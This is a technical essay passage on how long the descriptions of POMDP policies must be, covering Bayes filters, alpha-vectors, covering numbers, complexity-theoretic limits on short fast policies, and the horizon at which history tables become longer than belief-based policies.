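A filter with a short description may still need a large working memory. Zhang and Liu note that a belief consists of a fixed number of probabilities, but the number of digits in those probabilities can keep growing. After ten tiger growls from the left, the exact probability of tiger-left is 17¹⁰/(17¹⁰ + 3¹⁰), and the numerator alone has 41 bits. In general, if all the model's probabilities are multiples of 1/D, each update can lengthen the number stored for each state by as much as 2 log₂ D bits.

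The ordinary tiger agent can avoid this growth by storing the number of left growls minus the number of right growls instead of the fraction. This doesn't work for the restless tiger, because the exact belief there determines the whole sequence of growls. A growl from the left always leaves the probability of tiger-left above 0.7, and one from the right always leaves it below 0.3, so the latest growl can be identified from the belief. Undoing that update gives the previous belief, which identifies the growl before it, and so on. Each of the 2^t sequences of t growls therefore leads to a different belief, and storing the exact belief can take t bits, as much as storing the history itself.

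Rounding the belief stops this growth. *Stochastic Shortest Path with Energy Constraints in POMDPs* (2016) stores a belief as one integer from 0 to B for each state. With k bits per integer, this takes about |S|k bits at every step. For the restless tiger, k = 8 keeps the stored belief within about 0.003 of the exact one indefinitely, because old growls affect only the later digits. For the ordinary tiger, however, an 8-bit filter rounds the probability of tiger-right to 0 after four growls in a row from the left, and Bayes' rule can never raise it again. The decoder can prevent this by keeping every possible state's entry at 1 or more.

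*Finite Reliability Representations* (2026) gives a reason to merge nearby beliefs. If two beliefs predict almost the same next observation, that observation cannot reliably tell them apart, though they may still call for different actions. Poupart and Boutilier (2000), in *Value-Directed Belief State Approximation for POMDPs*, point out that a tiny error in a belief can greatly reduce reward, while a large one can be harmless. In their example, a faulty machine is likely to damage both of the parts it stamps. Treating the two faults as independent distorts the belief badly, but loses no reward if the later decisions about each part are separate.

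These independence assumptions matter because a factored model doesn't keep the belief small. Poupart and Boutilier explain that variables that start out independent usually become correlated over time, because each influences others. In the example with 20 variables, the model needs at most 160 numbers per action, but an exact belief can need 2²⁰ − 1, or about a million. Splitting the variables into groups and treating the groups as independent reduces this number. With four yes-or-no variables split into two pairs, the belief takes 6 numbers instead of 15. Poupart and Boutilier choose the groups by their effect on expected reward rather than by how closely the approximate belief matches the exact one.

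## The bits needed to map beliefs to actions

A filter gives the agent a belief at every step, but the policy also needs a rule that maps beliefs to actions. A common argument is that this rule is small because the belief has a fixed size. Malekzadeh and Plataniotis (2022) note in *Active Inference and Reinforcement Learning* that a belief always has |S| entries, whereas the number of possible histories multiplies with every step. They conclude that the memory needed to store a belief and its corresponding policy does not inherently grow over time.

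An agent that rounds its beliefs needs only a fixed amount of working memory to store them, but its policy can still have a long description, because a map with a fixed-size input can be very long. If the tiger agent rounds its belief to 8 bits, there are 256 possible beliefs. Listing an action for each takes 406 bits per time step, about as much as the entire history table for H = 8. With ten hidden states and 16 bits per probability, there are about 6 × 10³⁷ rounded beliefs, and by the same counting argument as for history tables, most maps on them have no description much shorter than the full list. A short description is possible only if the best action depends on the belief in some regular way.

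### Alpha-vectors

Suppose an agent in any finite POMDP has t actions left and commits to a conditional plan, which is a history table for those actions. Let α(s) be the plan's expected total reward if the hidden state is s. The list of these numbers, one per state, is called an alpha-vector. If the agent's belief is b, the plan's expected reward is Σₛ b(s)α(s), a linear function of b. The best achievable expected reward is the maximum of finitely many such functions, one per plan. To choose an action, the agent computes the sum for every stored vector, finds the largest and takes the first action of that vector's plan. Edward Sondik proved in 1971 that this representation is exact.

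A plan for t steps consists of a first action a and, for each observation o, a plan for the remaining t − 1 steps. If that later plan has vector α_o, the whole plan has the vector

α(s) = R(s, a) + Σₒ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) Z(o | s′, a) α_o(s′)

Let G_t be the set of vectors for t steps. There are |A| choices of first action and |G_(t−1)| choices of later plan for each observation, so before any are discarded

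|G_t| = |A| · |G_(t−1)|^|O|

with |G₀| = 1. The exponent |O| applies again at every step, so the number of vectors grows doubly exponentially with t. For the tiger problem, the recursion gives 3, 27, 2,187 and 14,348,907. These are also the numbers of possible history tables for one to four steps, as they must be, because each vector belongs to one table.

Many of these vectors are useless. The two-step tiger plan "listen, then open the right door after a growl from the left and listen again after a growl from the right" earns an average of 7.35 if the tiger is on the left and −16.85 if it is on the right. Listening twice always earns −2. Each of these plans is best for some beliefs. But a plan that listens and then always opens the door on the side of the growl earns far less than −2 wherever the tiger is, so we can discard its vector. A vector is also useless if some other vector beats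 it at every belief, even if no single vector beats it at all of them. Pineau, Gordon and Thrun explain in *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (2011) that testing for this requires solving a linear program with |S| variables for each vector.

Pruning has a large effect in the tiger problem:

| Actions left | Vectors before pruning | Vectors after pruning | Best action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
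| 1 | 3 | 3 | Open a door if at least 90% sure |
| 2 | 27 | 5 | Listen |
| 3 | 2,187 | 7 | Listen |
| 4 | 14,348,907 | 5 | Open a door if at least 93.3% sure |

With two or three actions left, listening is optimal at every belief, and opening a door does equally well only when the agent is certain of the tiger's position. The map for those steps is therefore a single action, even though the value function needs five or seven vectors. Alpha-vectors encode the expected reward at each belief, which often takes much more information than the action map.

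Few vectors remain after pruning partly because the tiger problem has only two hidden states. The belief is therefore a single probability p, and the value function is made of connected straight segments. The value of listening is the sum of two such functions, one for each growl, and it can bend only where one of them bends. If G_(t−1) has n vectors, each function has at most n − 1 bends, so listening contributes at most 2(n − 1) + 1 vectors. Each door contributes one more, since the problem resets after it opens. This limits G_t to 2^(t+1) − 1 vectors, or 31 for t = 4. Pineau and colleagues report that in practice the number of vectors after pruning often appears to grow only singly exponentially.

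Pruning may also remove no vectors. Krishnamurthy (2015) points out in *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* that in the worst case every vector is the best one somewhere. For example, in a guessing game, the environment secretly picks one history and one action before the agent starts, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if it takes that action after that history. The observations are fair coin flips and reveal nothing about the pick. Each table earns strictly more than any other at the belief that makes all of its history-action pairs equally likely and all other pairs impossible. With four steps and three actions, all 14,348,907 vectors are therefore necessary, although a history table for any one starting belief has just 15 entries. Here too the map from beliefs to actions is simple, since after each history the agent takes the action most likely to be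 the pick for that history.

### Maps for the beliefs the agent can reach

Most of these vectors are for beliefs that an agent with a known start never has, since it can reach at most one belief per history. For each reachable belief at each time step, we can keep one vector that is best there and discard the rest. The agent still acts optimally because the maximum at every reachable belief is unchanged. This leaves at most N vectors over the whole horizon, where N is the number of entries in the history table. For the four-step tiger problem, the pruned sets contain 20 vectors, but nine are enough for an agent that starts from 0.5.

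If each component takes k bits, N vectors take N(|S|k + log₂|A|) bits. A map for reachable beliefs is therefore longer than the history table by at most N|S|k bits, the number needed to write the vectors' components. For example, at 16 bits per component, the nine vectors for the tiger problem take 303 bits with their actions, while the four-step history table takes 24.

The decoder can avoid even this overhead by starting from b₀, using the filter to work out the reachable beliefs one step at a time, and reading an action from the description each time it finds a new combination of belief and time step. The map is then a bare list of actions, like the 159-bit list for the ten-step tiger problem. It has at most N entries, and fewer if different histories lead to the same belief at the same time step. The filter and map together are therefore longer than the table by at most the length of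 the filter. But if every history leads to a different belief, as happens while the agent listens to the restless tiger, the list is as long as the table.

Accepting a small loss of reward can make the map much shorter. Krishnamurthy describes a method by William Lovejoy that keeps only the vectors that are best at R chosen beliefs, which limits the map to R vectors per step. Every remaining vector is still the value of a real plan, so the agent never overestimates what it can earn. Pineau and colleagues bound the loss of such methods using δ, the largest distance from any reachable belief to the nearest chosen one. Distance here is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. Their theorem is for discounted rewards. Over a finite horizon without discounting, the same argument gives a loss of at most

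RδH(H + 1)/2

where R is now the difference between the largest and smallest reward. With t actions left, two vectors differ by at most tR in any component, so using the vector of a belief at distance δ costs at most tRδ. Adding this up over all steps gives the formula.

For two hidden states, 1/δ evenly spaced beliefs are enough. With R = 110 and H = 30, a total loss of at most 1 requires δ = 1/51,150, so about 1.5 million vectors cover all 30 steps, while the history table has more than a billion entries. The restless tiger has the same bound even though its histories all lead to different beliefs.

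The map's length, however, depends strongly on the number of states. The number of points needed to cover every belief over |S| states grows roughly as (1/δ)^(|S|−1). For a fixed |S| and a fixed loss, the map's length is polynomial in H, with a degree that grows with |S|. Pineau and colleagues call exponential growth with the horizon the curse of history and exponential growth with the number of states the curse of dimensionality. Using evenly spaced beliefs avoids the first but incurs the second. In their experiments, a very small set of well-chosen beliefs often gave good performance, sometimes with fewer beliefs than states.

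### Covering numbers

The beliefs an agent can reach may all lie in a small part of the belief space. In *What Makes Some POMDP Problems Easy to Approximate?*, Hsu, Lee and Rong take the set of beliefs reachable from b₀ by any sequence of actions and observations. They measure its size by its covering number, the smallest number of points such that every belief in the set lies within δ of one of them. For infinite horizons with discounted rewards, they prove that the time needed to approximate the best value from b₀ is polynomial in this covering number. Their algorithm searches the tree of future beliefs and, when it reaches a belief within δ of one it has already evaluated at the same depth, reuses the earlier value. A randomised version stores a list of beliefs and values for later use. Together with the model, that list describes a policy, so a small covering number also implies a near-optimal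 policy with a short description.

Hsu and colleagues' main example is Tag, in which a robot chases a target on a grid of 29 cells. The robot always knows its own position but sees the target only when they are in the same cell. Tag has 870 states, including those in which the robot has caught the target, and the reachable beliefs were found to span at least 860 dimensions. An earlier algorithm had still found an approximate solution in under a minute, although so many dimensions suggest a very hard problem. Hsu and colleagues' explanation is that the robot knows its own position, so each belief is spread over at most 29 target positions. The reachable beliefs form 29 separate pieces of 29 dimensions each, plus 29 single points.

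This lowers their bound on the covering number at δ = 0.1 from about 10³⁴²⁷ to about 10⁷⁶, which is still far too many beliefs to list. The bound can't by itself explain how a program solves Tag in a minute. Such programs must use only a tiny fraction of that many points.

Hsu and colleagues also identify three properties that can keep the covering number small. Very informative observations help because they rule out most states. Very uninformative ones can help too, because they leave beliefs smooth enough to be described well by a few numbers. The covering number can also be small when the order of actions doesn't matter. For example, if a robot moves around a large open grid without observing anything, its belief depends only on how often it has moved in each of the four directions. After 20 moves there are at most 1,771 possible beliefs, compared with about 10¹² sequences of moves.

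However, informative observations do not always keep the set of reachable beliefs small enough to cover with few points. Golowich and colleagues construct a POMDP with m states, a uniform start and a horizon of m. At each step, the agent sees the true state with probability 1/2 and a blank otherwise. Each action names two states, i and j, and moves the environment to j if it is in i. While the observations stay blank, the agent can shift probability between states in any pattern, so it can reach every belief whose probabilities are multiples of 1/m. For m = 20, there are about 69 billion such beliefs. They prove that the number of points needed to cover the reachable beliefs is exponential in m, even if each belief only has to be within a total variation distance of 1/2 of some point.

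Methods that cover everything the agent could reach fail on this example, but the map for any single policy is still short. Once a policy fixes the actions, there is only one all-blank history of each length, and it leads to one belief. After any other history, the agent has seen the state at least once, and since the moves are deterministic, it still knows the state exactly. So there are at most m + 1 beliefs at each step. For m = 20, a list of actions for every reachable belief has at most 400 entries and takes 3,458 bits, while the history table has about 10²⁵ entries.

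A policy's description length doesn't include the computation needed to find the policy. Hsu and colleagues prove that approximating the best value is NP-hard even if the beliefs reachable under an optimal policy have a small covering number, and even if a small number of alpha-vectors can represent that policy. Their proof encodes the problem of finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip that visits every vertex of a graph once, as a search for a randomly placed target. The optimal policy is a fixed path with about as many beliefs as the graph has vertices, so it is short to write down but hard to find. Given a suitable set of beliefs that covers those the optimal policy reaches, the computation again takes polynomial time.

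### Thresholds

When the best action changes at only a few boundaries in the belief space, the map can store those boundaries instead of vectors. By Krishnamurthy's alpha-vector theorem, the belief space divides into at most |G_t| convex regions with flat sides, each with a single action. If neighbouring regions share an action, the map doesn't need to store the boundary between them.

In the tiger problem, two boundaries per step are enough at every horizon. Opening a door resets the belief to 0.5, so the value of opening a given door is linear in p. The value of listening is convex in p. A line can be above a convex function only on a single interval, so opening the right door is better than listening on just one interval of beliefs. This interval extends to certainty because knowing where the tiger is can't be worth more than 11 points. An agent that knows can earn 10 points at once, after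 which the problem resets. An agent that doesn't know can listen for one step and lose 1 point, and on average the information can only help it. Opening the safe door is therefore never worse than listening when the agent is certain. The other door is symmetrical, so one cutoff per step describes the whole map.

The same argument applies to the restless tiger, where listing the reachable beliefs saves no bits. The cutoff for the t-th action has to separate at most 2^(t−1) reachable beliefs, so its position among them, in order of size, takes t bits. For H = 20, the cutoffs take 1 + 2 + ... + 20 = 210 bits in total and reproduce the optimal policy exactly, while the history table takes 1.66 million bits.

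Krishnamurthy's tutorial gives conditions that guarantee this kind of structure and can be checked without solving the problem. Suppose there are two states and two actions, and that the expected cost of the second action minus that of the first falls steadily as the belief rises. This property, called submodularity, means the difference can change sign only once, so the best policy switches from the first action to the second at a single belief. In one of Krishnamurthy's examples, the owner of a machine that may have deteriorated can judge its condition only from the quality of its products, and must decide whether to keep it or replace it at a fixed cost. If a single threshold suffices, the map takes k bits per time step, or k bits in total if the threshold doesn't change.

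With more than two states, a threshold becomes a surface. A flat surface takes |S| − 1 numbers to describe, while a curved one may take many more. A rising belief is also harder to define, because two distributions may have no natural order.

*A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (Pokou, 2026) defines the description length of a policy in fully observed problems through its boundaries, the set of states where its action changes. For a fixed family of prefix codes, the fewest bits that encode the optimal policy and the fewest that encode its boundaries differ by at most a constant. This is because the action stays the same inside each region, so a decoder that knows the boundaries needs only one label per region. The constant depends on the number of regions, so the bound stays constant only if this number does not grow with the problem.

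The definition carries over to POMDPs, since an agent with a filter in effect faces a fully observed problem whose states are beliefs. Pokou's conditions for simple boundaries are less useful, because the threshold theorem assumes both increasing differences and submodularity, which Pokou defines as opposite inequalities. Together they require the advantage of one action over another to stay constant as the ordered part of the state rises, so the best action would never change. The standard threshold result needs only increasing differences when maximizing rewards, or submodularity when minimizing costs. This mistake doesn't affect the argument about description length, which requires only that the number of regions be limited.

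A small number of boundaries also doesn't guarantee a short description, since one boundary can be very irregular. According to Pokou, describing the policy can take as much information as describing the value function if the regions break into more and more pieces, if they stop being convex, or if the best action no longer follows the order of the states.

### Storing the model instead of the map

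A policy can also compute each action when needed instead of storing the map from beliefs to actions. The description then consists of the POMDP, including its rewards, and the horizon. A fixed planner works backwards from the last step and picks the best action for the current belief, using a fixed rule to break ties.

For the tiger problem, the sizes and probabilities take 83 bits. The six rewards are whole numbers from −100 to 10 and take 7 bits each, or 42 bits. The horizon H = 20 takes 9 bits in the same prefix code as before, for a total of 134 bits. Raising the horizon to 1,000 adds only 10 bits. The planner adds a constant number of bits and may take far too long to be practical.

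Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that produces x in some fixed language whose programs mark their own end. Then

K(optimal policy) ≤ K(model) + K(H) + c

where c is the length of the planner and of the instructions that pass the model and horizon to it. It doesn't depend on either of them. An approximate planner satisfies the same inequality for the policy it computes, with its own constant.

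The inequality applies to the optimal policy that the planner selects, not to every optimal policy. If all rewards are zero, every history table is optimal, and most tables have no short description, but the tie-breaking rule selects a simple one. The reverse inequality can fail. For example, a POMDP may have a million random transition probabilities and one action that always gives the highest reward. The optimal policy of repeating that action can be described in a few bits, while the planner's description includes all the irrelevant probabilities.

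With a short loop added, this program can also generate the history table by running the planner on every history in order and printing the resulting actions. Conversely, a program that prints the table needs only a few more instructions to look up the action for a given history. So if H and |O| are known, the written-out table has the same K as the policy, up to a constant. The 20-step tiger table takes 1.66 million bits to write out, but its shortest program is at most 134 bits plus a constant.

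The large difference in length is therefore between a literal table, which uses a fixed number of bits for each entry, and a program that computes the entries. The shortest program for the table and the shortest program for the belief-based policy have almost the same length, K, because both describe the same function. A claim that belief-based policies are simpler than history tables therefore has to be about how the two are written down.

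### A POMDP for any table

For some POMDPs, none of these encodings saves any bits, because the model has to contain the whole table. Any history table can be turned into such a POMDP by making the hidden state the history so far. Each observation is equally likely whatever the agent does, and the environment adds it to the state. The reward is 1 if the agent takes the table's action for the current state, and 0 otherwise. Following the table earns a total reward of H, and no other policy is optimal because every history has positive probability.

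The filter for this POMDP is trivial to run. The agent has seen every observation, so its belief always assigns probability 1 to the true state. With histories numbered as before, the update is |O|·i + j, which a short program can compute. But each history leads to a different belief, so the map needs an action for each history. Alpha-vectors require even more numbers, since each vector has a component for every state. For H = 10 with two observations, one vector per history means 1,023 vectors with 1,023 components each, or more than a million numbers in place of 1,023 actions.

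Giving the decoder a planner doesn't help either, because the reward function specifies the right action for every history. For H = 20 with three actions and two observations, writing down these rewards takes the same 1.66 million bits as the table. If the table is incompressible, no description of the POMDP can be much shorter, because K(model) is at least K(table) − K(H) − c.

The construction needs as many states as there are histories, so the POMDP must grow exponentially with the horizon H. If |S|, |A|, |O| and the number of bits per probability and reward are fixed, and the probabilities and rewards are the same at every step, the model has a fixed length of B bits. There are at most 2^B such models, and for each horizon the planner outputs one table per model. The number of possible tables grows doubly exponentially with H, so at long horizons the planner outputs almost none of them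 for models of that size.

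## Why a short policy may have to be slow

A decoder that contains a planner can work from a very short description, but it has to solve the POMDP while the agent acts. In the 20-step tiger problem, a planner that tries every sequence of actions and observations examines 6²⁰ (about 3.7 × 10¹⁵) sequences before choosing the first action. Merging sequences that lead to the same belief leaves at most 400 combinations of belief and time step, so this problem is easy to solve. For harder POMDPs, the slow work can be done in advance, but the result cannot always be stored in a string that is both short and quick to use. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proves this under an unproven assumption that most complexity theorists accept.

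### The complexity classes involved

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with input length. P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. NP contains the problems in which every yes answer has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. For example, an assignment of true and false that satisfies a logical formula certifies that the formula is satisfiable. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

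The polynomial hierarchy lies between NP and PSPACE. Problems on its second level, Σ₂ᵖ, have the form "is there a short string x such that, for every short string y, a certain quick check succeeds?" Problems in NP use only the "there is" part, and each higher level adds one more alternation between "there is" and "for every". A quantified Boolean formula can have any number of alternations. Deciding whether such a formula is true is PSPACE-complete, meaning that the problem is in PSPACE and every other problem in PSPACE can be translated into it in polynomial time.

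P is contained in NP, NP in Σ₂ᵖ, and Σ₂ᵖ in PSPACE. Nobody has proved that any two of these classes differ.

### A formula as a POMDP

For fully observed problems with an explicit list of states, a program can find an optimal policy in polynomial time. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis show that hidden states make the problem PSPACE-complete even if the horizon is no longer than the number of states, so the difficulty doesn't come from extremely long runs.

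The problem is in PSPACE because a planner can explore the tree of possible futures one branch at a time. It stores only the current branch and some running totals, so its memory stays polynomial while its running time grows exponentially with H.

To show that the problem is as hard as any in PSPACE, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis turn a quantified formula into a POMDP. The formula consists of clauses, each of which joins a few variables or their negations with "or", and all the clauses must hold. Each variable is either existential ("there is a value") or universal ("for every value"), and the formula fixes their order. In slightly simplified form, the POMDP works like this:

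1. The environment picks one clause at random and keeps it hidden.
2. The variables get their values in order. The agent's action sets each existential variable. For each universal variable, the environment tosses a fair coin and the agent observes the result.
3. The hidden state records the chosen clause, the position in the order, the latest value and whether the clause is true yet.
4. After the last variable, the agent receives 1 if the chosen clause is true and 0 if it isn't.

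The agent never learns which clause the environment picked, so its expected reward is 1 exactly when its policy makes every clause true after every sequence of coin tosses. Such a policy exists exactly when the formula is true.

In the formula "for every x there is a y such that (x or y) and (not x or not y)", the agent sees x, sets y to the opposite value and always earns 1. If the formula instead starts with "there is a y such that for every x", it is false, and the agent has to choose y before seeing x. Half the time x will equal y, which makes one of the two clauses false, and the environment picked that clause with probability 1/2. The best expected reward is then 3/4.

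The POMDP stays small because each state tracks only one hidden clause. It needs m(4n + 1) states for m clauses and n variables, or 80,200 for 200 clauses and 100 variables. Recording the values of all n variables in the state would require at least 2ⁿ states.

### Why preparation in advance doesn't help

Corollary 1 of Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis concerns policies prepared in advance, with no limit on preparation time. Unless PSPACE = Σ₂ᵖ, no single polynomial-time algorithm can always return an optimal action for every POMDP, given the history so far and a polynomial-length string prepared for that POMDP.

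This doesn't follow from PSPACE-completeness alone, because a problem can be hard to solve and still have a short answer. If every variable in the formula is existential, the agent observes nothing useful and its policy is a fixed list of n values. Finding the best list is NP-hard, but writing it down takes n bits. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (Liberatore, 2004) gives a more extreme example, the halting problem, where the answer for each program is one bit but no algorithm can find it in every case.

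The proof supposes that suitable strings exist, along with a polynomial-time algorithm D that reads them. A quantified formula is then true exactly when

there is a string d such that, for every sequence of coin tosses y, the values that D returns from d and y make every clause true.

If the formula is true, the string for its POMDP has this property, because an optimal policy earns an expected reward of 1 and so cannot fail after any sequence of tosses. If the formula is false, no string has the property, since such a string would describe a policy that always makes every clause true. Given d and y, a program can run D and check the clauses in polynomial time. The condition therefore has the form of a Σ₂ᵖ problem, however many alternations the original formula has, so every problem in PSPACE would be in Σ₂ᵖ. The argument uses only the existence of d, so the time needed to prepare d does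 not matter.

A formula with 100 variables, alternately universal and existential, and 200 clauses of three variables each can be written in 4,900 bits. Each of the 600 places in the clauses takes 7 bits to name a variable and 1 bit to mark whether it is negated, and each of the 100 variables takes 1 more bit to mark it as universal or existential. A policy table that lists only the agent's choices for existential variables, at one bit each, has 2 + 4 + ... + 2⁵⁰ entries and takes about 280 terabytes. A planner that works from the formula may have to try 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, assignments.

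The corollary concerns growth over an infinite family of POMDPs, so it doesn't rule out a short, fast policy for this formula or any other single formula. Many formulas of this size have some regularity that makes them easy. But if PSPACE ≠ Σ₂ᵖ, no compression scheme can keep both the policy's length and its running time polynomial for all formulas.

### The filter is the easy part

The Bayes filter runs quickly on these POMDPs. The observations carry no information about which clause the environment picked, so each of the m clauses keeps a probability of 1/m. The agent only has to track which clauses are already true. With 200 clauses, it can store this set in 200 bits and update it by checking each clause once.

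In any POMDP with an explicit list of states, one belief update takes about |S|² multiplications. Exact probabilities grow by only a limited number of bits per step, so even exact filtering takes polynomial time.

The difficulty therefore lies entirely in the belief-to-action map. If a short, fast map always existed, the filter and the map together would form a policy that the corollary rules out. In the formula POMDP, the map has to find a value for the next variable that keeps the rest of the formula true, given the clauses not yet true. This requires solving another quantified formula, which is often almost as hard as the original.

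This obstacle differs from the one in the counting argument, which is that most history tables have no short description of any kind. The 280-terabyte table does have a short description, of 4,900 bits plus a fixed planner. The corollary applies to the shortest program that also runs in polynomial time, which may be far longer than that description.

### Accepting a small loss

The formula POMDP is of little use for judging an agent that can accept a small loss. If a formula is false, the best policy may fail for only one clause and one sequence of tosses. With 200 clauses and 50 universal variables, that failure would lower the expected reward by only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. Golowich and colleagues point out that the 1987 proof shows hardness only for exponentially small errors.

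Golowich and colleagues extend the limit to larger errors and longer descriptions. For any fixed ε > 0 and c > 0, suppose that every POMDP of size n with rewards between 0 and 1 has a policy within ε of optimal that can be described in at most 2^((log n)^c) bits, and that one polynomial-time decoder can run all these descriptions. Then the exponential hierarchy collapses to its second level, meaning that its higher levels add nothing. This hierarchy resembles the polynomial one but allows exponentially long strings and checks.

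Lengths of this kind are quasi-polynomial. For n = 1,000 and c = 2, with logarithms to base 2, the limit is about 10³⁰ bits, compared with 10⁹ for n³ and 10³⁰¹ for 2ⁿ. The decoder may run in time polynomial in the length of its whole input, which includes the description, so the theorem also allows quasi-polynomial time.

The proof needs POMDPs in which a wrong answer lowers the expected reward more than it does in the formula POMDP. Golowich and colleagues take them from Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001), *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. For any problem in PSPACE, a program can build a POMDP whose best expected reward is at least p if the answer is yes, and less than p − 3ε if it is no.

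A program can now sample runs instead of checking every possible one. Given a candidate description, it simulates the policy N times and accepts if the average total reward is at least p − 2ε. If the correct answer is yes, some short description gives a policy worth at least p − ε, and if it is no, every policy is worth less than p − 3ε. Either way, the program can be wrong only if the sample average differs from the policy's true value by more than ε.

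If the total reward always lies between 0 and q, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of such an error to exp(−2Nε²/q²). Taking N = q²/ε² keeps this probability below 14%. With q = 100 and ε = 1, that is 10,000 simulated runs. Golowich and colleagues use q where the inequality has q², so their stated number of runs is too small for large q. The correct number is still polynomial, so the theorem holds.

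A randomised program could therefore check short descriptions as certificates for every problem in PSPACE, including whether a formula is unsatisfiable. Earlier theorems show that quasi-polynomial certificates for unsatisfiability would make the exponential hierarchy collapse.

The theorem is consistent with the short maps that come from a grid of evenly spaced beliefs, because those maps are short only when the number of states is fixed, and in the theorem it grows with n. The limit does not apply to POMDPs with sufficiently informative observations.

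### Compact models without hidden states

This difficulty can arise without hidden states if the model is compact. Liberatore studies fully observed problems in which each state is a setting of true-or-false variables, as in the example of the coffee-fetching robot, and Boolean circuits compute the transition probabilities and rewards. Since n variables give 2ⁿ states, a policy that lists an action for every state can be exponentially longer than the model.

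In Liberatore's construction, the agent first watches the environment generate a random formula over n variables, with (2n)³ clauses of three variables each. The agent then declares the formula satisfiable or unsatisfiable, and the environment sets each variable to true or false at random. Declaring "unsatisfiable" always earns 2. Declaring "satisfiable" earns 2ⁿ⁺¹ if the assignment satisfies the formula and 1 otherwise.

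If the formula has no satisfying assignment, declaring "satisfiable" earns 1, which is less than 2. If it has at least one, the environment draws one with probability at least 1/2ⁿ, so the expected reward for declaring "satisfiable" is at least 3 − 1/2ⁿ. The optimal policy therefore declares "satisfiable" exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

There is only one such decision problem for each n, and it covers every formula of this form with n variables. A short, fast policy for it would be a single string of polynomial length that lets a program decide in polynomial time whether each of those formulas is satisfiable. P/poly is the class of problems that can be solved in polynomial time with one such string per input length. Liberatore concludes that if compact models always had short, fast optimal policies, all of NP would be in P/poly. By a known theorem, the polynomial hierarchy would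 then collapse to its second level.

Liberatore also cites a different proof by Allender and colleagues (2002), which needs only the weaker assumption that PSPACE is not contained in P/poly and also applies to approximately optimal policies.

The agent already sees the full state in these problems, so a Bayes filter would be useless. The hard part is again choosing the action. This becomes easy if the model lists every state, because an optimal policy then needs at most H|S| entries and a program can compute it in polynomial time. The limit for POMDPs is stronger in this respect because it holds even then.

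### Searching only among short policies

A designer with limited storage might look for the best policy that fits in that storage, even if longer policies would earn more reward. Mundhenk (2000) shows in *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* that this restriction lowers the complexity of the planning problem from PSPACE-complete to NP^PP-complete.

A typical problem in PP is deciding whether at least half of all assignments satisfy a given formula. A problem is in NP^PP if its yes answers have short certificates that a program can check in polynomial time when it gets immediate answers to PP questions. Here, the certificate is the policy, and checking it means computing its expected reward by summing over exponentially many possible runs. Each term is easy to compute, so the difficulty is in adding up so many. Mundhenk proves that evaluating a small policy is PP-complete.

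Evaluating a full history table takes one pass through its entries, with a filter update for each entry. The time is polynomial in the table's length, but only because the table is so long.

Planning is still hard when restricted to short policies. Liberatore notes that NP^PP contains the entire polynomial hierarchy, so its hardest problems are at least as hard as any in the hierarchy. Mundhenk's result also gives another argument against every POMDP having a short, fast optimal policy. If every POMDP had one, searching among short policies would solve the unrestricted planning problem, and PSPACE would be contained in NP^PP. Liberatore uses the same argument for compact models without hidden states.

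Storing expected rewards can take more space than storing actions, as with the alpha-vectors for the tiger problem. If each action has only a few possible outcomes, an agent that knows the expected reward from every state can find its best action by looking one step ahead. Computing expected rewards from a policy may require a sum over exponentially many futures. Liberatore concludes that, unless Σ₂ᵖ = NP^PP, some short policies have value functions with no description that is both short and fast to evaluate.

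### Length against running time

The three ways to store an optimal policy compare as follows in the worst case, for horizons no longer than the number of states:

| Form | Length | Time to choose an action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter and planner | The model and the horizon, plus a fixed program | Exponential in H for tree search; not polynomial for any planner unless P = PSPACE |
| Filter and fast stored map | Not polynomial in the model's length unless PSPACE = Σ₂ᵖ | Polynomial |
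| History table | Exponential in H with two or more observations | One lookup |

The limits on fast planners and on short, fast maps depend on unproved assumptions, but the length of the planner encoding, the speed of the filter and the size of the table do not. If P equalled PSPACE, a planner could choose every action in polynomial time, and the model itself would be a short, fast policy for every POMDP. Liberatore proves the corresponding statement for compact models without hidden states. A proof of the limit on short, fast policies without assumptions would therefore also prove that P ≠ PSPACE.

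AI systems settled several old questions in complexity theory in late 2026, but not the ones that matter here. On October 26, OpenAI published an algorithm that decides in less than exponential time whether formulas with three variables per clause are satisfiable. This refutes the exponential time hypothesis, that no such algorithm exists, and the proof checker Lean confirmed the result. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the algorithm still takes more than polynomial time, so it doesn't show that P = NP. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced its own refutation the same day.

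On November 23, both companies released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. This result doesn't imply P ≠ NP either, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). In early December, Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) still described P versus NP as unsolved. Whether PSPACE differs from P or from Σ₂ᵖ also remains open.

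The refutation affects two other results by Golowich and colleagues, both about the time needed for planning. One is that no algorithm can be much faster than theirs when observations are informative. The other is that planning remains hard if the observations help to distinguish only individual states, not every pair of beliefs. Both proofs assume the exponential time hypothesis, so both results now need new proofs. The limits on short, fast policies do not rely on the hypothesis.

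## When the table is shorter

A history table is shorter at short horizons because it takes only a few bits to cover a few steps, while a belief-based policy has to include the model's probabilities even if the agent acts only once. In some problems, the table stays short at long horizons too, because the agent can receive only a few different histories or can ignore most of what it observes.

### The break-even horizon

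Suppose the belief-based policy takes F bits in total, for the filter, the map and any part of the decoder that counts. The history table is longer when N log₂|A| > F. Substituting the formula for N and solving for H gives

H > log_|O|(1 + F(|O| − 1)/log₂|A|)

The 1 makes almost no difference when F is large, so the break-even horizon is about

log_|O|(F(|O| − 1)/log₂|A|)

rounded up to a whole number of steps.

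F appears only inside the logarithm, so multiplying it by |O| adds one step to the horizon at which the belief-based policy becomes shorter than the table. With four actions, a million-bit belief-based policy is shorter from H = 19 if there are two observations and from H = 7 if there are ten. A policy a thousand times longer would add ten steps with two observations and three with ten.

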